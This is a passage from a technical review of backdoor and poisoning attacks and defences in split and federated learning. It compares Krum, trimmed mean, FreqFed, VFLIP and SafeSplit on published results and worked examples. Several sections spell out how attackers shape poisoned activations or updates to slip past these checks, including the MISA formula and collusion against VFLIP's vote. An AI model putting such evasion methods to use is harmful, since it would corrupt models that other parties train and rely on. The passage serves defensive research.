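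Clustering methods sort the updates into groups. HDBSCAN builds a hierarchy of dense regions and keeps the groups that remain stable as the density threshold changes, so the user doesn't have to choose the number of groups beforehand. FreqFed (Fereidooni et al., 2024) applies the discrete cosine transform to the models and then clusters their low-frequency components.

The remaining methods do not try to identify the attacker. Clipping shrinks any update longer than a set limit, so a limit of 6 would turn E's (0, 9) into (0, 6). The server then adds random noise to try to mask what remains of the backdoor. In pruning, the server sets some of the finished model's weights to zero. Adversarial neuron pruning perturbs the weights to find the most sensitive ones, then removes them.

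Krum works well against backdoors in federated learning. In *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics* (2026), four clients trained a fault classifier, and the attack success rate was 94.9% with plain averaging, 49.8% with trimmed mean or median, and 6.4% with Krum. Image tests in *Towards Understanding Quality Challenges of the Federated Learning for Neural Networks* (2022) gave the same ranking, and the median and trimmed mean stopped working as the share of malicious clients grew. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018) objects that such rules assume the clients' data are alike and suppress the backdoor only by discarding updates. Krum can also make the attack easier, because a malicious update that it selects replaces the whole model.

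### Why the comparison fails when clients take turns

Krum's scores lose much of their meaning in sequential split learning because each client starts from the model its predecessor left. Suppose training moves the model's two weights halfway towards the point that best fits a client's data. Four honest clients have identical data, which (16, 16) fits best, while a malicious client pulls towards (16, 12). If all five started from (0, 0), the honest clients would each send (8, 8) and the malicious one (8, 6). The honest updates would score 0 and the malicious one 8, so Krum would reject the malicious update. Now suppose they take turns instead, with the malicious client fourth.

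| Turn | Client | Starting weights | Update | Krum score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Honest | (0, 0) | (8, 8) | 104 |
| 2 | Honest | (8, 8) | (4, 4) | 26.5 |
| 3 | Honest | (12, 12) | (2, 2) | 10.5 |
| 4 | Malicious | (14, 14) | (1, −1) | 16.5 |
| 5 | Honest | (15, 13) | (0.5, 1.5) | 9 |

The honest clients have identical data, yet their scores range from 9 to 104, and the malicious client's score falls in the middle. The scores here mostly reflect how far training had progressed when each client took its turn. Multi-Krum, keeping three updates, would accept the malicious one and reject two honest ones. Krum would choose the update from turn 5, which came from an honest client, but that client started from the weights the attacker left behind.

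Rieger and colleagues set out three obstacles that a defence in this setting has to overcome:

- **No data access.** The server cannot inspect the training samples, and it should not need validation data either. This rules out FLTrust, a federated defence in which the server scores updates against a small trusted dataset of its own. It also rules out a method that examines the outputs of the network's second-to-last layer, because a U-shaped server does not hold the last layers.
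- **Non-comparable updates.** As in the example, clients' updates differ because their starting models differ. This also defeats FoolsGold, another federated defence, which penalises clients whose updates look too much alike. It assumes that colluding attackers push in the same direction, but in split learning the colluders start from different models too.
- **Contamination of later clients.** A poisoned model becomes the base for everyone who follows, so a check at the end of the round comes too late.

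Repeating the round without the suspects does not remove the third obstacle. The attacker can have one client behave well the first time and poison the repeat, so the server needs a defence during the repeat as well. An outlier detector that always excludes someone would also force endless repeats, even when there is no attack. Krum also returns the model with the lowest score, but the server needs the newest clean one. Choosing an early model discards every honest client's training after it.

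### What happened when researchers tried them in split learning

Rieger and colleagues adapted three of these methods to U-shaped split learning and tested them on CIFAR-10 against their semantic backdoor. They chose Krum because it looks for a safe subset of models, FreqFed because it tries to classify every model, and clipping with noise because it doesn't try to identify poisoned models. For a fair comparison, they ran Krum on the Euclidean distances between updates and gave FreqFed the same step-by-step rollback as their own defence, SafeSplit. They set the IID rate to 0.6, which gave the most uneven data in their experiments.

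With no defence at that IID rate, attack success was 44.7% and main accuracy was 59.5%. SafeSplit reduced attack success to zero, which none of the three borrowed methods did. Krum and FreqFed kept main accuracy at a comparable level, but clipping with noise did not. Outlier detection is difficult in this setting because honest clients with uneven data look different from one another. FreqFed failed even with the rollback, which suggests that contamination was not its only problem. Sheybani and colleagues later included k-means clustering and noise among their own baselines.

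Vertical split learning avoids two of the obstacles. All clients train at once, and every sample in a batch passes through the same version of the model, so the server can compare samples directly. Dou and colleagues therefore applied the borrowed rules to samples instead of clients. Their server joined the four clients' activations for each sample into one vector. Multi-Krum kept the vectors closest to their neighbours, trimmed mean removed the extreme values in each position, HDBSCAN clustered the vectors, and the noise baseline added Gaussian noise to them. The two pruning methods worked on the trained top model. One client ran the VILLAIN attack on 1% of the CIFAR-10 training data.

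| Defence | Attack success | Main accuracy | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 84% | n/a |
| Trimmed mean | 57% | 83% | 1 point |
| Multi-Krum | 48% | 77% | 7 points |
| HDBSCAN | 55% | 82% | 2 points |
| Added noise | 57% | 83% | 1 point |
| Pruning the largest weights | 67% | 80% | 4 points |
| Adversarial neuron pruning | 48% | 82% | 2 points |

Every method helped a little, but the best two, Multi-Krum and adversarial neuron pruning, still let the attacker succeed on about half of the triggered pictures. Pruning lost less than a third as much accuracy as Multi-Krum. Without a defence, the attack succeeded 76% of the time, compared with the 98.57% that Bai and colleagues originally reported with four participants and the same poisoned data rate. Dou and colleagues gave the clients a small fully connected network and started the poisoning at round 80 of 120, which may account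 for part of the gap. The borrowed methods might have done worse against the attack at its original strength.

The starting points did not differ, so they cannot explain these failures. The defences more likely failed because honest activations already vary a great deal. For example, a truck and a bird produce very different vectors. The malicious client also supplied only one of the four parts of each joined vector, so the honest parts account for most of the distance that Multi-Krum measures. VILLAIN places its pattern where activations vary most, which helps keep the altered values inside the range that trimmed mean accepts. Multi-Krum lowers accuracy for a similar reason, since it discards unusual honest samples along with the poisoned ones.

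Across Dou and colleagues' other datasets and attacks, the lowest attack success under any borrowed method was 17%, with adversarial neuron pruning against BadVFL on MNIST. Some attacks succeeded more often with a defence than without one. On ImageNette, BadVFL succeeded on 43% of triggered pictures with no defence, 62% after pruning and 65% with HDBSCAN. Differences between training runs may explain these increases, but they also make a drop of a few points elsewhere in these results weak evidence that a defence works. When three of eight clients were malicious, all five attacks tested on CIFAR-10 succeeded at least 73% of the time against every borrowed method, and one succeeded 98% of the time against HDBSCAN.

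Dou and colleagues also ran the methods on U-shaped split learning with ten clients, two of them malicious, placing the sample filters where the head's activations reach the server. Attack success on CIFAR-10 was 94% without a defence and fell to 66% with trimmed mean, 58% with Multi-Krum, 57% with noise, 44% with adversarial neuron pruning, 39% with HDBSCAN and 38% with ordinary pruning. Ordinary pruning rose from last in the vertical test to first here, while Multi-Krum dropped from joint first to fifth. Pruning may do better here because a U-shaped attacker can poison through false labels, which don't alter the activations but have to change the server's weights. Neither pruning nor Multi-Krum is a safe default, because their ranks depend so heavily on the configuration.

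### SplitFed, where robust averaging does apply

*SplitFed* (2020) introduced split federated learning, a hybrid that uses two servers. *MISA* (Wan, Ning and colleagues, 2023) describes one round of this training.

1. The fed server sends every client the same bottom model, which covers the layers up to the cut.
2. Each client runs its data through the bottom model and sends the activations and labels to the main server.
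3. The main server computes the gradients for each client's batch, returns the gradient at the cut to that client, and combines the clients' gradients to update the top model.
4. Each client updates its bottom model and uploads it to the fed server.
5. The fed server combines the bottom models into one for the next round.

Since all bottom models in a round start from the same weights, the fed server can replace plain averaging with Krum, trimmed mean or the median. For the top model, Liu and colleagues distinguish two versions in their survey of split learning for language models. In SFL-V1, the main server averages gradients from all clients, so it can use a robust rule too. In SFL-V2, it processes the clients' activations one after another in random order and updates the top model each time, which brings back the contamination problem on the server.

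SplitFed at first looked naturally resistant to poisoning because, as Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues (2022) reasoned in *Security Analysis of SplitFed Learning*, a client with fewer weights has less room to hide an attack. In their experiments, 20 of the 100 clients were malicious and knew the honest clients' updates. The attackers shifted the average honest update by the largest multiple of the negative standard deviation that would still get past the server's rule. They aimed to reduce accuracy, not to plant a backdoor.

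Khan and colleagues concluded that the attack reduced accuracy one fifth as much in SplitFed as in federated learning, but the difference depends heavily on where the network is cut. For the image network AlexNet on CIFAR-10, with trimmed mean as the defence, accuracy fell by 49.3 points in federated learning. In SplitFed it fell by 9.05 points when the client held the smallest share of the network and by 41.42 when it held the largest. The median generally limited the loss better than trimmed mean, by about 11 points at most.

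Wan and colleagues pointed out that earlier studies had attacked only the bottom model, or the labels, and had overlooked the activations. The activations train the top model, so a client can damage layers it never holds. In MISA, their attack, the malicious client replaces each activation vector x with

x̂ = 0.05x + 0.95x̄ − 1.5δ,

where x̄ is the mean of the attackers' activations for the same label and δ is their standard deviation. Almost every poisoned vector therefore sits 1.5 standard deviations below the mean, close enough to pass as ordinary variation, and the small share of x keeps the vectors from being identical. For the bottom model, the attackers push their weights as far from the honest average as they can while keeping the sum of squared distances to the honest models no larger than that of the most outlying honest model. A rule based on distance then has no reason to reject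 them.

The test used CIFAR-10 with 100 clients, 20 of them malicious. The table shows accuracy under each rule, with Khan and colleagues' tailored attack for comparison. Unlike MISA, that attack requires knowledge of the server's rule.

| Rule | No attack | Tailored attack | MISA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 52.13% | 10.00% | 36.94% |
| Trimmed mean | 73.78% | 46.01% | 40.81% |
| Median | 72.79% | 42.01% | 34.93% |

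Krum lowered accuracy by about 21 points before any attack, and the tailored attack, MISA, then reduced the model to guessing among ten classes. Krum's accuracy fell the least of the three rules under MISA, but partly because it had less to lose. Poisoning only the activations lowered accuracy by 4.57 to 5.90 points, depending on the rule. Under Krum and the median, poisoning both the activations and the bottom model did more damage than the sum of their separate effects. This was not the case under trimmed mean, where poisoning the bottom model alone accounted for 29.96 of the 32.97 points lost. Wan and colleagues attribute the extra damage to a mismatch between the two halves of the network.

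Both studies found that attacks grow stronger as the client holds more of the network, but they disagree about the effect of uneven data. Khan and colleagues found attacks stronger on IID data, while Wan and colleagues found them weaker. Wan and colleagues' comparison is cleaner because they changed only the distribution of CIFAR-10, whereas Khan and colleagues compared CIFAR-10 with a different dataset of handwritten characters. Even with almost uniform data, MISA reduced accuracy by about 20 points.

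MISA is an untargeted attack, so these figures do not give a backdoor's success rate in SplitFed. A backdoor could still use the same route, because a robust rule at the fed server checks only the bottom models, not the activations. Xie and Lyu (2025) point out more generally in *HealSplit* that federated defences assume access to complete updates from every client, which no single server has in SplitFed.

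The choice of rule also depends on what the attacker changes. *TOFD* (Xie, Huang and Lyu, 2026) tested borrowed rules on MNIST with 100 clients, 20% of them malicious, and data evenly mixed across all clients. The table shows main accuracy for these rules, including Bulyan, which applies Krum repeatedly and then trimmed mean.

| Rule | Poisoned inputs | Poisoned activations | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
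| Plain averaging | 10.73% | 91.87% | 10.69% |
| Trimmed mean | 10.28% | 92.59% | 10.43% |
| Median | 88.85% | 75.13% | 75.94% |
| Krum | 91.96% | 77.91% | 78.90% |
| Bulyan | 10.33% | 91.71% | 10.99% |

Krum and the median protected the model from poisoned inputs, but against poisoned activations they did worse than plain averaging. One possible reason is that averaging dilutes each poisoned contribution among 100 clients, while Krum relies on a single update each round, which may be a carefully disguised malicious one. Bulyan's collapse is harder to explain, since its first step is Krum, and it suggests that the settings of these rules matter as much as the choice of rule. With uneven data and both kinds of poison, Krum's accuracy fell from 85.09% when 5% of clients were malicious to 70.02% when 25% were.

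## 2024: VFLIP checks whether clients' activations fit together

The rules that Dou and colleagues borrowed from federated learning compare one sample with another, and samples differ widely even when every client is honest. In vertical split learning, the server can also compare the clients within a single sample. Their activations describe different features of that sample, so they should fit together even if they don't look alike. If three clients send activations typical of a truck, the fourth client's activations should be typical of a truck too. Cho, Han and colleagues (2024) use this idea in *VFLIP*, which they describe as the first defence designed for backdoors in vertical split learning.

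VFLIP exploits a limit on clean-label attacks. During training, the attacker puts its trigger only on samples of the target class, such as birds. Once the system is in use, the attacker puts the trigger on other samples, such as trucks. The triggered activation then appears alongside truck-like activations from the other three clients, a combination that never occurred in training.

### From prediction errors to a vote

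VFLIP uses a masked autoencoder, a network trained to fill in hidden parts of its input. The defence works as follows for N clients.

1. When the split network has finished training, the server takes the activations that all clients sent in the last epoch (the last pass through the training data) and standardises them.
2. The server trains the autoencoder on two alternating exercises. In one, the autoencoder predicts one client's activations from those of all the others. In the other, it predicts them from a single other client's.
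3. The server sets a threshold for each client i, tᵢ = μᵢ + ρσᵢ, where μᵢ and σᵢ are the mean and standard deviation of the prediction errors for that client on the training activations. The usual value of ρ is 2.
4. When a new sample arrives for classification, the autoencoder predicts each client's activations hᵢ from each other client's activations hⱼ. The error is s(j→i) = ‖ĥ(j→i) − hᵢ‖, where ĥ(j→i) is the prediction.
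5. Each error above tᵢ counts as one vote against client i. The server flags a client that has more than N/2 votes.
6. The server removes the flagged activations, and the autoencoder rebuilds the activations of all clients, honest ones included, from what remains. The top model classifies the rebuilt version.

The server needs no clean data for this, since the autoencoder trains on activations from the poisoned training set, including those of triggered birds. Zhao and colleagues still count VFLIP among the defences that rely, explicitly or implicitly, on clean reference activations. VFLIP does not rely on them explicitly, but the claim of implicit reliance is partly right, because the autoencoder would learn to accept triggered trucks if the last epoch contained enough of them.

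VFLIP runs its check only at prediction time and leaves the backdoor in the top model, so the server has to run the check on every prediction. VFLIP rebuilds a suspected client's activations because the top model expects an input from every client, and permanently removing a client would usually require retraining the whole system.

In an invented example, each client sends a single number. Clients A, B, C and D send values near 1, 2, 1 and 2 for trucks, and near 6, 7, 5 and 6 for birds. Client D is malicious and raised some of its bird values to 9 during training. Every client's threshold is 3.5. For a new truck, A, B and C send 1.2, 1.8 and 0.9, while D sends 9. Given the value from A, B or C, the autoencoder predicts 2 for D, the usual value for a truck. Given D's 9, which appeared only with birds in training, it predicts 6, 7 and 5 for A, B and C.

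| Client checked | Value sent | Error predicting from A | From B | From C | From D | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.2 | – | 0.2 | 0.2 | 4.8 | 1 |
| B | 1.8 | 0.2 | – | 0.2 | 5.2 | 1 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | – | 4.1 | 1 |
| D | 9 | 7 | 7 | 7 | – | 3 |

Only D has more than two votes, so the server removes its 9. The autoencoder rebuilds the four values as roughly 1, 2, 1 and 2, and the top model classifies the picture as a truck. If the picture had been of a bird, the autoencoder would have predicted 6 for D, and the error of 3 would have stayed below the threshold. The server would have missed the trigger, but "bird" would have been the correct answer.

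### What Cho and colleagues found

Cho and colleagues tested VFLIP on three image datasets, on NUS-WIDE, which combines images with text, and on Bank Marketing, a set of financial records. They ran every experiment five times. They used two attacks. VILLAIN adds a pattern to the activations. In BadVFL, a 2023 attack unrelated to the one of the same name by Naseri and colleagues, the attacker replaces its part of a target-class sample with data from another class and then adds a trigger.

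Attackers who knew the training labels started poisoning at epoch 5 and poisoned 50% of the samples available to them. Attackers who had to infer the labels started at epoch 20 and poisoned 10%. These percentages only make sense as shares of the target class, since a clean-label attacker poisons no other samples. On CIFAR-10, they correspond to 5% and 1% of all data.

| Attack on CIFAR-10 | Labels known | Malicious clients | Attack success, undefended | With VFLIP | Main accuracy, undefended | With VFLIP |
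|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadVFL (2023) | No | 1 of 4 | 30.6% | 14.0% | 77.3% | 75.1% |
| VILLAIN | No | 1 of 4 | 87.0% | 3.2% | 76.8% | 75.2% |
| BadVFL (2023) | Yes | 1 of 4 | 97.5% | 5.5% | 76.9% | 75.5% |
| VILLAIN | Yes | 1 of 4 | 99.8% | 2.8% | 75.5% | 73.9% |
| BadVFL (2023) | Yes | 3 of 8 | 99.4% | 8.1% | 74.6% | 70.6% |
| VILLAIN | Yes | 3 of 8 | 100.0% | 5.7% | 71.6% | 68.4% |

With four clients, VFLIP reduced attack success close to that of a clean model in most cases and lowered accuracy by 1.4 to 2.2 points. Against VILLAIN with known labels, pruning, adversarial neuron pruning and added noise all left attack success above 99%. VFLIP did worst on Bank Marketing with three attackers among eight clients, where about 17% of the attacks still succeeded.

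Cho and colleagues also varied the strength of VILLAIN's trigger from 0.1 to 4.5, and VFLIP remained effective throughout. A weak trigger may produce errors too small to reach the threshold, but they credit the rebuilding step with removing what the vote misses. That step is sensitive to how the autoencoder is trained. When they trained it only to predict one client's activations from all the others, accuracy on ImageNette fell to between 25% and 41%, compared with 70% to 73% with both exercises.

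The adaptive attacker in the VFLIP paper tries to corrupt the autoencoder's training data. In the last epoch, it puts the trigger on some samples outside the target class, such as trucks, so that the autoencoder learns to treat the trigger as normal on them. As the attacker did this more often, attack success rose slightly against VFLIP but fell sharply against an undefended model, because the server still labelled the triggered trucks "truck".

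The deception therefore has a drawback for the attacker, but only because the last epoch still trains the top model. If the server collected the activations in a separate pass afterwards, without updating the top model, that drawback would disappear. The experiment also tests only one way of evading the check.

### Two later tests with weaker results

Dou and colleagues and *ProtoGuard-SL* each compared VFLIP with their own defence, and both found VFLIP less effective than Cho and colleagues had. All three teams ran VILLAIN on CIFAR-10 with one malicious client out of four.

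| | Cho and colleagues (labels inferred) | Dou and colleagues | *ProtoGuard-SL* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client network | VGG19 | 4 fully connected layers | 4 fully connected layers |
| Start of poisoning | Epoch 20 of 50 | Round 80 of 120 | Round 20 of 80 |
| Poisoned data rate | 10% of target class | 1% of all data | 5% |
| Trigger strength | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Attack success, undefended | 87% | 76% | 92% |
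| Attack success with VFLIP | 3% | 17% | 35% |
| Main accuracy, undefended | 77% | 84% | 80% |
| Main accuracy with VFLIP | 75% | 76% | 65% |

Accuracy fell by 2 points in the first test, 8 in the second and 15 in the third. The different attack settings do not explain the gap very well, because Cho and colleagues had already tried triggers weaker than 1 and poisoned as much as 90% of the target class, and VFLIP remained effective. The client network does not explain much either. When *ProtoGuard-SL* switched to VGG-19, the network Cho and colleagues used, attack success under VFLIP was still 27% and accuracy was 68%.

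A more likely explanation is that the autoencoder was undertrained. Both later tests used batches of 5,000 samples, so one pass through the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training pictures takes only ten steps. If the autoencoder had the same batch size and ran for the 20 epochs that Cho and colleagues used, it trained for only 200 steps. This is a guess, because Dou and colleagues give no settings for VFLIP's autoencoder or for ρ. But undertraining would explain both the weaker detection and the lower accuracy, since the top model receives only the autoencoder's reconstructions.

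Dou and colleagues say VFLIP loses accuracy because it often flags honest activations. That may be part of the cause, but VFLIP rebuilds every client's activations whether or not it flags anyone, so it can lose accuracy even when it flags no honest activations.

The two tests agree on VFLIP's rank, though they are not fully independent because Zhihao Dou is an author of both. Across the 20 combinations of attack and dataset in Dou and colleagues' main comparison, attack success against VFLIP ranged from 7% to 32% and was always lower than against the borrowed methods. It was also lower in all nine combinations in *ProtoGuard-SL*, where it ranged from 27% to 39%. Their BadVFL is the attack by Naseri and colleagues, so those results do not repeat the BadVFL tests by Cho and colleagues.

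### A retest on realistic data

Zhao and colleagues, who had no defence of their own to promote, ran eight defences against nine attacks on five datasets whose features divide naturally between parties. They averaged the results over all attacks and target classes. They measured accuracy with macro-F1, which combines precision and recall and weights every class equally. The last column, added here for comparison, is 100% divided by the number of classes.

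| Dataset | Clients | Classes | Macro-F1, undefended | With VFLIP | Attack success, undefended | With VFLIP | 100% ÷ classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KUHAR | 2 | 18 | 62.81 | 0.31 | 20.48% | 6.18% | 5.6% |
| PTB-XL | 3 | 5 | 41.86 | 5.12 | 49.48% | 24.44% | 20.0% |
| Satellite | 16 | 4 | 63.73 | 18.73 | 37.33% | 30.56% | 25.0% |
| Vehicle | 2 | 3 | 83.70 | 22.44 | 73.68% | 33.62% | 33.3% |
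| NUSWIDE | 5 | 2 | 78.08 | 41.94 | 82.80% | 50.00% | 50.0% |

VFLIP lowered attack success on every dataset, but it ruined the classifier. The remaining attack success is close to what a model would score if it gave the same answer to every input. Such a model would have 100% attack success when the target was its one answer and 0% otherwise, which averages over all targets to the figure in the last column. On NUSWIDE, macro-F1 was 41.94 on both triggered and clean inputs, which also suggests that the input no longer affected the predictions. On Satellite, VFLIP held attack success below 10% for three of the four target classes and raised it for the most common class.

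The collapse is probably due more to the settings than to the principle. Zhao and colleagues kept the CIFAR-10 settings for every dataset, arguing that a real server cannot tune a defence for each new task. Cho and colleagues had adjusted ρ and the training length for ImageNette. On their own version of NUS-WIDE, with four clients and five classes, VFLIP lowered accuracy by about 2 points against VILLAIN. A defence that needs such adjustment is still hard to deploy, because the server does not know which inputs carry a trigger and so cannot measure attack success while it tunes.

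The retest also measured whether triggered inputs regained their correct labels, which the attack success rate does not measure. If the model labels a triggered truck as a ship when the attacker wanted some other label, the attack has failed but the prediction is still wrong. Macro-F1 on triggered inputs was lower with VFLIP than with no defence on all five datasets. On Vehicle, for example, it fell from 35.66 to 21.30.

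### Why the vote needs several honest clients with related features

The vote works only if one client's features help to predict another's. If client C in the example held features that look the same for trucks and birds, the best prediction of D's value from C's would be D's average, whatever the picture showed. The error would then measure only how far D's value was from its average, and a trigger hidden among ordinary values would go undetected. CIFAR-10 is a favourable test because the parts of one photograph are closely related. Records held by different companies may be much less closely related.

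VFLIP needs more than two clients. If only A and D took part, A's value and D's 9 would not fit together, and nothing would show which was wrong. The published rule flags a client only if it receives more than N/2 votes. With two clients, as on KUHAR and Vehicle, that means two votes, but each client has only one other client to vote against it, so VFLIP could never flag anyone. Zhao and colleagues nonetheless report strong detection on Vehicle, so their version presumably counts votes differently. U-shaped split learning has the same problem, since one client supplies all the activations for a sample. When Dou and colleagues tried VFLIP in that setting, attack success on CIFAR-10 fell from 94% to 38%, and accuracy fell from 67% to 56%.

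Colluding attackers weaken the vote further. If they put their triggers on the same training samples, the autoencoder learns that those triggers belong together, and only honest clients' activations can then produce votes against the attackers.

| Clients | Votes needed to flag one | Most colluding attackers the vote can handle | Honest clients left to supply votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0 | – |
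| 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 8 | 5 | 3 | 5 |

At each of these limits, the server catches an attacker only if every honest client's activations count against it. If one honest client has uninformative features, the server could miss the attacker. With four attackers among eight clients, each attacker can receive at most four votes against it, so the server flags none of them. With five attackers, their activations can supply five votes against each honest client. The server would then remove the honest activations and rebuild the sample from the poisoned ones.

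Cho and colleagues require fewer than half of the clients to be attackers. They tested VFLIP with three attackers among eight clients, the most this allows, and it still kept attack success on CIFAR-10 below 9%. Dou and colleagues also tested three attackers among eight clients, and attack success ranged from 21% to 39% across five attacks, compared with 9% to 17% when one client in four was malicious. Zhao and colleagues found that attackers who shared a target succeeded almost as often against most defences as against none. When two attackers had different targets, VFLIP could suppress one backdoor while making the other more successful.

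## 2025: SafeSplit checks the server's weights after each client

A server in the U-shaped configuration cannot use VFLIP's check, because only one client holds data on each sample. Rieger and colleagues presented SafeSplit at the NDSS security conference in February 2025 and describe it as the first backdoor defence that a server can run in this configuration. After each client trains, the server checks how its own layers, the backbone, have changed, rather than examining the activations. If the change looks suspicious, the next client starts from an earlier version of the model.

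### Why the server inspects its own weights

In U-shaped split learning, a malicious client can replace the head and tail just before passing them to the next client. If the server asked to inspect those layers, the client could submit clean ones and pass on poisoned ones. The backbone stays on the server and changes only through backpropagation, so the server checks the same backbone that the next client will use.

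The poison reaches the backbone through the gradients. Suppose the client labels a car in front of a striped background as a bird and returns the gradient g of the resulting loss with respect to the backbone's output. For a fully connected backbone layer with input a, the server then changes the weights by

ΔW = −ηδaᵀ,

where η is the learning rate and δ is the gradient after the server has carried it back to that layer. The false label alters δ and therefore the weights. The client can make the change smaller by shrinking g, but then the backbone learns less of the backdoor.

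A client could try to avoid this by teaching the backdoor only to the tail, which the server never sees. Rieger and colleagues tested this attack with a malicious client that alternated between clean batches, on which it trained normally, and batches that included poisoned samples. On the poisoned batches, the client used the server's forward pass to get predictions but updated only the tail and sent no gradients back, so the backbone received only clean training. Attack success was 0% even with no defence, and they concluded that an attacker has to change the backbone.

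That conclusion is plausible for their default ResNet-18 split, where the tail is a single layer. Such a tail can only reweight features that the backbone already computes, and a backbone trained on clean pictures is unlikely to compute one for stripes behind a car. The conclusion is less certain for their VGG11 split, where the tail has 4.2 million parameters, consistent with two fully connected layers. A tail of that size could learn some new features, but they report no tail-only attack on VGG11. They also don't report an attacker who trains the head and tail together against an imitation of the backbone.

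### The argument from low frequencies

In the first of SafeSplit's two tests, the server uses the discrete cosine transform to extract the low-frequency part of each client's change to the backbone, then compares these parts. The idea comes from federated learning. In *FreqFed*, Fereidooni, Pegoraro and colleagues (2023) based it on two earlier observations: most of the energy in a network's weights (the sum of the squared coefficients) lies in the low frequencies, and networks learn low frequencies before high ones. They expected a backdoor to shift energy in the low frequencies because it forces the model to learn an artificial link between a trigger and a label.

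Rieger and colleagues add that, when clients take turns, the attacker has to undo what honest clients have already taught the model, which they expect to require large low-frequency changes.

Part of the support for this argument concerns a different kind of frequency. In *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018) trained a six-layer network to reproduce a sum of ten sine waves with frequencies from 5 to 50. The network learned the slow waves first, even when the fast ones were larger. Frequency there describes how quickly a network's output changes as its input changes, whereas in SafeSplit it describes how quickly the numbers in a weight matrix change from one row or column to the next. The two can differ completely, because reordering the neurons changes the matrix but not the function. For small triggers, the sine-wave result may even count against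 the argument. A red rectangle flips the output by altering a few pixels, and such an abrupt local change is a high-frequency feature of a function.

The scores themselves are better evidence. Rieger and colleagues plotted them over about 500 training turns and report a distinct gap between malicious and honest updates. The low-frequency test could work even if the explanation for it is wrong. If the order of the neurons is arbitrary, the low-frequency coefficients are an arbitrary sample of the update, and distances within a large sample roughly follow distances between the full updates. The test would then resemble Krum's score on a compressed update. Running SafeSplit's own procedure on the full updates would help to settle this, but Rieger and colleagues report no such run. Their comparison with Krum does not settle it, because Krum also selects a different checkpoint.

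### How the algorithm works

The server keeps the backbones from the last N training turns, where N is the number of clients. Each backbone belongs to a checkpoint that also includes the head and tail the client produced in that turn. After every turn, the server does the following:

1. For each stored backbone Bᵢ, it computes the low-frequency part of the update, Sᵢ = DCT_low(Bᵢ − Bᵢ₋₁).
2. It measures the distance ‖Sᵢ − Sⱼ‖ between every pair of updates. The frequency score Eᵢ is the sum of the N/2 + 1 smallest distances from update i.
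3. It computes a second score, Rᵢ, from the rotational distance, a measure of how far the weights have turned.
4. It lists the N/2 + 1 checkpoints with the lowest Eᵢ and the N/2 + 1 with the lowest Rᵢ, and accepts only those on both lists.
5. It goes back from the newest checkpoint until it reaches an accepted one. The next client trains from there.

The fifth step is the checkpoint rollback, which keeps as much of the honest clients' training as the two lists allow.

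Here is an invented example with ten clients, in which the clients in turns 4 and 10 are malicious. Each list has six places.

| Turn | Client | Frequency score | On the list? | Rotational score | On the list? | Accepted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Honest | 42 | No | 1.2 | Yes | No |
| 2 | Honest | 38 | No | 1.7 | No | No |
| 3 | Honest | 35 | Yes | 1.1 | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | Malicious | 61 | No | 2.6 | No | No |
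| 5 | Honest | 33 | Yes | 1.0 | Yes | Yes |
| 6 | Honest | 30 | Yes | 1.5 | Yes | Yes |
| 7 | Honest | 29 | Yes | 1.8 | No | No |
| 8 | Honest | 36 | Yes | 1.4 | Yes | Yes |
| 9 | Honest | 31 | Yes | 1.6 | No | No |
| 10 | Malicious | 58 | No | 1.3 | Yes | No |

The attacker in turn 10 has an ordinary rotational score but an abnormal frequency score. The server rejects turn 10, then turn 9, and goes back to checkpoint 8. This also discards an honest client's work from turn 9. Client 1 trains next, starting from checkpoint 8.

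Each client signs its head and tail and passes them on with those of the clients before it, and the server tells the next client which pair to use. A rejected client keeps its place in the queue, so an honest client that the server wrongly rejects gets another chance in the next round.

Two details of the printed algorithm could cause problems. Rejected backbones stay in storage, so the server could return to a checkpoint it rejected a turn earlier if its scores look better against a different set of checkpoints. The first step also subtracts the immediately preceding backbone, even after a rollback. In the example, client 1 starts from checkpoint 8, but the formula subtracts checkpoint 10. The client's computed update would therefore include the reverse of all changes from turns 9 and 10, and the client could look suspicious for undoing the poison. An implementation can avoid the second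 problem by storing each client's true starting point, and Rieger and colleagues' implementation may do so.

### What the honest majority does and does not provide

Rieger and colleagues assume that most clients are honest. With ten clients, at most four can then be malicious, and the six honest ones are just enough to fill a list of six. If five clients were malicious, each list would include at least one malicious checkpoint, however well the scores separated malicious checkpoints from honest ones.

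The honest majority also prevents an attacker from inflating honest updates' scores by submitting extreme updates. An honest update's frequency score adds up only its six smallest distances, so it can't exceed the sum of its distances to the six honest updates. This bound holds for the printed algorithm, which counts the update's zero distance to itself as one of the six. The prose description instead counts the six closest *other* updates. With four malicious clients, an honest update has only five other honest ones, so at least one of the six distances would be to a malicious update, and the attacker could inflate it.

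None of this formally guarantees detection. The server is certain to reject a malicious checkpoint if all six honest ones have lower scores on at least one of the two measures, but there is no proof that they will. A malicious update can fall in the middle of the honest ones, as in the earlier example of clients taking turns, and then the server may accept it even though most clients are honest.

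### How often the server rejects honest work

The lists have the same length whether or not anyone attacks. With ten clients, two lists of six share at least two checkpoints (6 + 6 − 10) and at most six, so the server rejects between four and eight of the ten stored checkpoints after every turn, even if all ten clients are honest. Rieger and colleagues do not give these counts, which follow from the rule in their algorithm.

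Rejecting an old checkpoint does no harm if the server accepts the newest one, so the important measure is how often it rejects the newest honest update. If honest scores are exchangeable, meaning that the newest update is as likely as any other to take any given rank, the newest update misses the frequency list 40% of the time. The second list can only add to the rejections. The figures below are calculated rather than measured.

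| How the two lists relate | Checkpoints accepted out of 10 | Chance that the newest honest update is rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Identical | 6 | 40% |
| Independent of each other | 3.6 on average | 64% |
| As different as possible | 2 | 80% |

This conflicts with Rieger and colleagues' own requirement that a defence be able to accept every model when there is no attack. SafeSplit avoids the endless repeats that worried them, because the two lists always share at least one checkpoint and so the rollback always ends. But it cannot accept all ten checkpoints at once.

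Real updates are probably not exchangeable. Honest updates tend to shrink and become more alike as training converges, which would favour the newest one and shift rejections to older checkpoints. This fits SafeSplit's report that honest scores leave the accepted range "only occasionally". Uneven data would have the opposite effect. A hospital with unusual patients might have updates that look odd in every round, so another chance in the next round would not help it. Sheybani and colleagues later found that an adapted, frequency-only version of SafeSplit passed over the newest honest model 86.37% of the time.

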